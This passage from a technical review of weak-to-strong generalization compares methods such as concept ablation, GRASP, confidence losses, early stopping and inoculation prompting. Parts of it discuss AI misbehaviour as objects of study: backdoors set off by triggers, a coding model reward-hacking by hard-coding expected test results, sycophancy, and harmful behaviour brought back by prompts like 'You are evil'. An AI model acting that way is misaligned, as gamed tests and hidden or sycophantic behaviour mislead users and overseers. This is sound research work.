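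Groups close to this limit are common. The 32-layer base model described earlier gets 89.6% of level-5 MATH problems wrong, which caps the penalty at 0.48 bits per problem, compared with 0.93 bits at level 1. Of 200 trusted problems at level 5, only about 21 would have a correct weak label. The developer could merge neighbouring levels, but the adversary can then exploit differences in difficulty within the merged group. With equally many problems at each level, merging levels 4 and 5 gives the adversary 0.01 bits, which is harmless, while merging all five gives it 0.13 bits. If even the merged group has almost no correct labels, the developer has to drop that group's weak labels or replace them with trusted ones.

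The method weakens quickly as the difficulty score gets worse. Suppose that the score in the invented example puts 20% of the hard inputs in the easy group and 20% of the easy inputs in the hard group. The supervisor's error rates in the two measured groups become 12% and 33%. The student's features still separate hard inputs from easy ones inside each measured group, which gives the adversary 0.09 bits, about two thirds of the 0.14 bits under the plain penalty. The λ at which training favours dropping the useful feature rises only from about 1.3 to about 1.9.

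If the difficulty score comes from models misled by the supervisor's cue, the adversary learns about the cue's errors from the difficulty group, so the student is penalised little for encoding the cue. The student can then imitate the supervisor, whereas a noisy score makes it lose useful features.

### Removing a named concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues in 2025, removes a cue without an adversary. The developer finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept and subtracts it during fine-tuning, so the updates cannot build on the concept. In the cue example, this avoids one difficulty with the penalties, because the student is not penalised for the slight overlap between the truth and the cue. With the cue removed, using the truth lowers the loss on weak labels by 0.03 bits,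 and nothing offsets this small incentive.

Later work has used the method against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that CAFT greatly reduced several such behaviours in more than one family of models. On Gemma 3 models, training was more stable at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

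The accuracy cost depends on whether the task needs the concept. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* objects that ablation deletes the concept even where the pretrained model uses it legitimately, the same problem that Joshi and colleagues found with word overlap. Its alternative, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single direction in the change to each weight matrix. It then discards that model and fine-tunes again from the start, and at every step removes the part of the update g that lies along the direction:

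new g = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Here u and v are the output and input sides of the direction. The model keeps whatever it already had along that direction but cannot add to it. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP cut harmful answers to unrelated questions about fivefold. The best competing method matched that reduction, but its performance on the task collapsed.

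GRASP can be used without identifying the cue, but it assumes that the unwanted trait is the same in every example and changes the weights more than the task does. A supervisor's cue might meet these assumptions if it affected most of the labels. If it affected only the hard inputs, the strongest direction could well be the task itself, and GRASP would then stop the student from learning the task.

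Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, also use a penalty, but apply it only to selected features and in only one direction. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give bad advice in a single field, which also made it give harmful answers on other topics. They then selected 20 internal features that produced the harmful answers when strengthened and suppressed them when weakened. The penalty is the square of how far each feature moves from its level in the original model in the harmful direction, so it does not penalise anything the model had before fine-tuning.

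Averaged over six fields, a strong penalty reduced harmful answers by 93%. Performance on the intended task fell by 4.1% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The test was fairly demanding, because the intended task was to give bad advice, which probably shares features with the behaviour the penalty suppresses. Penalising random features did not reduce harmful answers.

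Other methods change how much a concept contributes to training and leave its representation in place. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. The developer can filter out the data that the concept explains, subtract a score for the concept from the reward, ask for the concept in the training prompt, or add it to the activations during training. The last two give the model less to gain from learning the concept, because it is already present. The researchers planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data. All four methods reduced the traits, but filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits.

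None of these experiments used labels from a weak supervisor, and in most of them the task did not require the unwanted trait. Also, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, the harmful behaviour gradually returned even under a strong penalty. The model had apparently found other features in the same layer that produced the same behaviour, and adding those to the penalised set kept the behaviour lower. Weak labels that follow a cue likewise push a student towards using it, and the student could rebuild the cue from features that nobody has named. A developer who removes a concept should therefore keep repeating the test on trusted hard inputs after the first epoch.

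## Discouraging imitation without removing features

Some methods change which answer the student gives from its features without changing the features themselves, as an error penalty does. The developer can change the training targets, stop training sooner, pass the labels through models of intermediate size, retrain only the last layer, or change the training prompt. These methods suit a student that could solve many hard inputs but tends to give the supervisor's answer instead. None of them rewards the student for hiding how hard an input is, so they avoid the direct cause of the 15-point loss in the invented example with 1,000 inputs.

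### Why a student does not copy every mistake

Students often outperform their supervisors after ordinary fine-tuning. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain why in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A student tends to give similar inputs, such as a question and its paraphrase, the same answer. If a mislabelled input has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student can copy the mistake only by getting the neighbours wrong too, which raises its training loss. For example, suppose ten paraphrases of a question have seven right labels and three wrong ones, and the student answers all ten alike. It disagrees with three labels if it is right and with seven if it is wrong, so training favours the right answer.

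Their formal condition for this is expansion. It holds if every sufficiently large group U of mislabelled inputs satisfies

share of correctly labelled inputs that neighbour U > c × (share of mislabelled inputs that belong to U)

for some number c. The student matters as well as the data. Lang and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and copy every mistake. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences improves on the rule.

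The theory assumes that the supervisor mislabels fewer than half of the inputs in each class. The 12-billion-parameter model in *FinVeriQA* breaks this assumption, because it mislabeled five of the eight requests for advice. A student that gives similar requests the same answer would fit those labels best by mislabeling all of the requests.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the student's resistance. They call it misfit, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels after training. Their theorem is

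student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth. It requires that the student chooses from a convex set of functions, such as all linear functions of fixed features, that it finds the best fit to the weak labels, and that the set contains the truth. The proof is geometric. The student's function is the point in the set closest to the supervisor's, so the lines from it to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality.

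In a simple example, each input has independent properties u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The truth is 2u + z and the supervisor's label is 2u + ½z + v, so the supervisor's squared error is ¼ + 1 = 1.25. A student that can use u and z but not v learns 2u + ½z. Its misfit is 1 and its error is 0.25, which is exactly the supervisor's error minus the misfit. A student that can also use v copies the supervisor, with a misfit of 0 and an error of 1.25.

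Misfit is misleading when the student lacks something that the supervisor gets right. Suppose we add a property w to both the truth and the weak labels, but the student can't use it. The supervisor's error is still 1.25 and the student still learns 2u + ½z, but the misfit rises to 2 and the student's error to 1.25. The theorem no longer applies, and its formula would give a negative error. Misfit can also mislead after an error penalty. In the invented example, the student that lost its features disagrees with more of the weak labels than the student that kept them, yet it is less accurate.

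Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the convexity assumption by averaging over training runs. In their analysis, a student is sure to beat its supervisor if its predictions match the average of the supervisors that could have produced that student. They approximated this average by combining several supervisors trained on different data, and students of the combined supervisors had lower test loss than students of a single supervisor. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between supervisors but keeps the ones they share.

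These arguments explain how a student avoids its supervisor's mistakes, but not where it gets abilities that the supervisor lacks. In the model of Moniri and Hassani described earlier, those abilities come from pretraining. The target is the sum of two functions, each depending on one direction in the input. One direction is easy to learn and specific to the task, like the vocabulary of a new language. The other is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, like logical reasoning. One step of training on the supervisor's labels teaches the student the easy direction and preserves what it already learned about the hard one. But Moniri and Hassani warn that too much of this training can make the student forget the hard direction, because the supervisor never learned it and training on its labels does nothing to preserve it.

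### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues designed a loss that lets a student keep an answer that it is sure of when the weak label disagrees. For a yes-or-no task it is

loss = (1 − α) × (log loss against the weak label) + α × (log loss against the student's own answer)

The weak label is a probability, such as 30% "yes", while the student's own answer is rounded to 0 or 1. This is equivalent to training on a single mixed target:

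target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

For each batch, the method computes the student's probability of "yes" on every input and sets a threshold at the median, so that half of the answers round to "yes". It then trains the student towards a mix of these rounded answers and the weak labels. The weight α on the student's answers starts at 0, because early in training the student has barely learned what the task is and its answers would be poor targets. α rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

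Suppose the true answer to a hard question is "yes", the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30%, and the threshold is 50%. With log loss, the push on the student's score for "yes" equals the target minus the student's current probability of "yes".

| α | Target | Push if the student gives "yes" 80% | Push if the student gives "yes" 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 30% | −0.50 | −0.25 |
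| 0.5 | 65% | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 82.5% | +0.025 | +0.275 |

Ordinary training moves the student towards the supervisor's mistake. With α at 0.75, the student instead keeps its answer and becomes more confident in it. But if the student had started at a 45% probability of "yes", its rounded answer would have been "no", the target would have been 7.5%, and the loss would have moved it further towards the mistake.

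The threshold stops the student from satisfying the second term by giving every input the same answer. A median threshold assumes that the two classes are equally common. For other datasets, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of each class from the weak labels, so errors concentrated in one class would shift the threshold. With the *FinVeriQA* labels, the threshold would round only 3 of 60 answers to "advice", so the student's own targets would be wrong for at least five of the eight requests.

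In the 2023 experiments on 22 language datasets, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In the few settings where the loss worked best, the student's answers were correct more often than they matched the labels it had trained on. Burns and colleagues did not report these results by difficulty, so they don't show how much of the gain came from hard inputs.

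The loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small. It also helped little or hurt performance when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. The threshold is practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which rules out chess moves and written solutions. A variant without a threshold multiplies the student's probabilities by the supervisor's to get the target. It beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did clearly worse than the main version.

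Burns and colleagues also tried general ways of making a student fit its labels less closely: stronger weight decay, dropout, updates restricted to a few directions per layer, and random noise in the weak labels. None brought a significant improvement, so the benefit described above seems to come from using the student's own answers as targets.

### When the student's own answer is wrong

The confidence loss reinforces the student's answer whether or not it is right. Suppose that the loss is strong enough for the student to keep its answer wherever it disagrees with the weak label, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. In a group of inputs where the student is right on a share a and the supervisor on a share s, the loss protects a right answer from a wrong label on a(1 − s) of the inputs. It protects a wrong answer from a right label on (1 − a)s of them. The net gain over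 copying the labels is

a(1 − s) − (1 − a)s = a − s

In the invented example, the supervisor is right on 60% of the 500 hard inputs. A student that is right on 90% of them keeps 180 right answers that imitation would have made wrong and 30 wrong answers that it would have corrected. A student that is right on 40% keeps 80 such right answers and 180 such wrong ones, leaving it 20 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor.

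Before using the loss, a developer should therefore use trusted labels to compare the student's accuracy with the supervisor's in each difficulty group. The comparison should use the student's accuracy early in training, when the loss starts to reinforce its answers, rather than the accuracy it could reach with true labels. If the student is worse than the supervisor on hard inputs, the developer could set α to 0 for those inputs and leave it unchanged for the rest. This would require a difficulty score for every training input.

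The loss also distorts the student's confidence. Suppose the supervisor gives its answers a probability of 60% on hard inputs. With α at 0.75, the student's target for its own answer is 90% when it agrees with the supervisor and 85% when it disagrees, regardless of how often the student is right. These targets suit a student with 90% accuracy on hard inputs, but one with 60% accuracy would be overconfident by about 28 percentage points. Confidence regularization, which Utama and colleagues used on BERT, instead lowers confidence where a cue predicts the label.

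### Replications and later tests

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at these model sizes.

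Most of EleutherAI's other attempts failed. Neither a penalty on uncertain predictions nor training only on the inputs where the student was unsure was convincingly better than ordinary training. The team also trained simple classifiers on the student's middle-layer activations and used them to discard suspicious weak labels or to replace all the labels, which usually gave worse results than leaving the labels alone. The team suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but acknowledges that larger models might behave differently.

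*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested the loss on CAI-Harmless, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, with students from the GPT-2 series. It used an α of only 0.2 because the rounded answers are noisy in small batches, and found a slight improvement. Xu and colleagues tested the loss on the same dataset and a second one, HH-RLHF, with six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models on each. The table gives the average accuracy over the six pairs.

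| Training loss | CAI-Harmless | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 95.23% | 67.36% |
| Confidence loss | 95.15% | 67.96% |
| Reverse log loss | 94.93% | 68.03% |
| Reverse log loss for unsure labels, log loss for the rest | 95.54% | 68.38% |
| Weighted sum of log loss and reverse log loss | 95.31% | 68.65% |

The confidence loss was worse than log loss for five of the six pairs on CAI-Harmless, by at most 0.4 points, and better for all six on HH-RLHF, by up to 1.7 points. The drops and gains in accuracy were both small in these tests, and the gaps between supervisor and student were far smaller than the one behind the jump from 25% to 80%.

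Reverse log loss swaps the two models' roles in ordinary log loss, adding up, over the possible answers, the student's probability times the negative logarithm of the supervisor's. If the supervisor gives "yes" 60%, ordinary log loss is lowest when the student also gives it 60%, but reverse log loss is lowest at 100%, so the student gets a clear signal even from an unsure supervisor. Using reverse log loss only for unsure labels beat ordinary log loss for all 12 pairs. But supervisors are often unsure on hard inputs, and where they lean towards the wrong answer, reverse log loss pushes the student towards certainty in it. Xu and colleagues report only average accuracy, which would not show this effect.

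### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A student that trains on weak labels for long enough starts to fit their mistakes. When Burns and colleagues trained large students on chatbot comparisons from much weaker supervisors, accuracy rose and then began to fall well before the students had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best point, which they found by "cheating" with true labels, added about 5 points of PGR. On the language tasks, it added about 15 points compared with training to the end.

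The confidence loss provides some of the same benefit as early stopping. For large gaps between supervisor and student, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones improved results by about 15 points after ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Stopping early helps less if the student already imitates fewer of the supervisor's errors.

When to stop training depends on the kind of error in the labels. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training, because the student could not predict the flips and needed many examples to average them out. Stopping early would have lost part of that gain. When the labels contained the supervisor's real mistakes, the student often improved at first and then began to imitate them.

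A developer with trusted labels can find the stopping point with little compute, since one training run produces all the candidates. The four-cell table described earlier can show whether a student is learning the supervisor's mistakes or forgetting features from pretraining. Stopping sooner helps in both cases, but a stronger error penalty would make the forgetting worse.

### Shorter steps from supervisor to student

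Bootstrapping replaces one large step from supervisor to student with several small ones. The weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for the next one, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess. Ordinary training there recovered a good part of the gap when supervisor and student were close in size, but little when they were far apart. They used two intermediate models, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. The final students recovered more of the gap than those that learned directly from the weakest supervisor, and the largest students benefited most.

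Training through a chain of intermediate students brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on chatbot comparisons. On those tasks, PGR did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so smaller steps could help less. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that a chain of chess students did better than direct training, which suggests that the 2023 result was not specific to the GPT-4 family.

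EleutherAI tried a version without intermediate models. The team used the trained student to relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels, and repeated the process. Performance did not consistently improve. Many repetitions might lead the student towards whatever pattern it learns most easily, whether or not that is the intended task.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* has the strong model write new labels before any fine-tuning. The developer puts a few weakly labelled examples into the prompt, asks the model to answer the remaining questions in the same way, and fine-tunes it on those answers. In one example, the goal was to teach a model to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the supervisor, Falcon 7B, answered John Wayne. GPT-3.5, prompted with other pirate answers,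 kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

The argument for this method includes a lower bound on what ordinary fine-tuning can achieve in a simple linear model. Suppose that a term of strength η pulls the student back towards its pretrained state. Its squared error is then at least

(1 / (1 + η))² × (supervisor's squared bias) + (η / (1 + η))² × (untouched student's squared bias)

If both squared biases are 1, the best choice is η = 1, which still leaves an error of at least 0.5. Staying close to the pretrained model therefore replaces part of the supervisor's bias with the student's own. Relabelling avoids this only if the student can already answer the questions and the weak labels merely show what kind of answer to give. On questions too hard for the student, the new labels contain its own mistakes.

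### When the supervisor is easy to imitate

A student resists errors most easily when it can't predict them, as the SciQ tests described earlier showed. Burns and colleagues also tested a mix of predictable and random errors. They took the labels of a classifier that used 300 of the student's features and flipped some of them at random. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to that of the classifier before the flips.

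They then made imitation as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The student could fit the labels just by agreeing. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss helps the student keep its own answers where they differ from the supervisor's, so it can't help if the two are already the same.

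Future students may be closer to this case. Larger students in the 2023 experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but nobody had trained them to predict a small language model's answers. Models train on vast amounts of human writing, however, so they may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including any mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have inflated their results.

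Before training the student on weak labels, a developer can check whether the supervisor's mistakes are easy for it to imitate by asking it to guess the supervisor's answers on trusted inputs. If, among equally hard inputs, the student often guesses the supervisor's wrong answers, the mistakes are easy to imitate, and neither the confidence loss nor early stopping is likely to be enough.

### Retraining the last layer

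A student that imitates its supervisor may still keep the information needed to answer correctly. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes on the final layer of a large model, and compared average accuracy on several language tasks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the untouched model, true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with true labels | 78% |
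| Full fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning. The weak labels made the right answer easier to read from the model's features, even though the model's own answers were worse than the probe's.

Burns and colleagues connect this with work on misleading cues by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), who found that a model fine-tuned on biased labels can give very biased answers even when its features represent the intended concept well. This suggests that a developer with a small set of trusted labels could fine-tune the student on weak labels, freeze every layer except the last, and fit a new last layer on the trusted labels.

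In the earlier example of a supervisor that follows a cue, the cue matches the truth on 60% of hard inputs. Suppose that the student also has a feature that matches the truth on 90% of them, and that the two are wrong independently of each other. Write both as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A last layer trained on true labels for hard inputs would learn

log-odds of "yes" = 2.20 × (truth feature) + 0.41 × (cue)

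The student always follows the truth feature, assigning its answer 93% probability when the cue agrees and 86% when it doesn't. The cue keeps a small weight that matches how reliable it is. On the same example, the conditional penalty without the true answer led the student to drop the truth feature and keep the cue.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that an error penalty or too much training has removed. With only a few hundred trusted labels, the new layer can also fit noise, so it needs strong regularization and separate trusted labels for testing. The trusted sample should include many hard inputs that the supervisor got wrong.

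The developer can also strengthen useful features before training on any labels. For the chatbot comparisons, Burns and colleagues first trained the students to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing them which reply people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model with the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the best point according to true labels, PGR reached 30% to 40%.

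### Asking for the mistakes during training

Inoculation prompting means requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and removing that request at test time. One of the methods that Bhalla and colleagues compared also puts such a request in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in four settings, none of which used labels from a weaker model.

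The setting closest to weak labels that follow a cue used restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambience always had high ratings and the others always had low ones, and the test data reversed this pattern. Telling an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the training prompt to rate reviews that mention ambience higher prevented most of the accuracy loss that the cue would have caused. In another setting, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on coding solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four instructions, it still solved more problems than before training.

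The losses in accuracy were mostly small. On greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right solution, most instructions that told the model to trust the user made it less likely to agree with wrong users later. Most of these also slightly lowered its accuracy on the problems but raised it on a different mathematics task. On data without the unwanted behaviour, task performance did not drop significantly, though one model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. The wording mattered a great deal, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

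For weak labels, the instruction could ask the student to answer as the supervisor would, mistakes included. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour before training, the better it usually worked, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. A developer could therefore check, before training, whether the instruction makes the student agree more often with the supervisor's wrong labels. This method needs a student that can imitate its supervisor on request, which is the case where the confidence loss fails.

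Inoculation prompting does not remove the ability to imitate. Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, trained models on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil. The models behaved normally by default, but a system prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought back the harmful answers, and "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that the training ties the behaviour to a region of prompts, and that the behaviour can still partly spread to other prompts. A student trained this way might repeat its supervisor's mistakes whenever a user's request resembles the training instruction.

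*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Riché, Tan and colleagues train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the real task. They then keep only the second. This worked even for an ability that no prompt could bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the model did not know. Models trained with the adapter learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas an instruction did not prevent models from learning the cipher.

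Across nine setups, adapters gave the best observed balance between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, ahead of concept ablation and instructions, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly also tended to keep less of the wanted one. With weak labels, the natural training data for the first adapter would be trusted inputs that the supervisor got wrong, paired with its answers. Most of these inputs would be hard, so the adapter could take over the student's behaviour on hard inputs in general, and the suppression could also weaken the abilities the student needs there.

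Suppressing a wrong answer also does not give a model the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested the method on a version of the greatest-common-divisor problems designed to prevent shortcuts. The model had to reject the user's false claim and solve the problem itself, which inoculated models rarely did.
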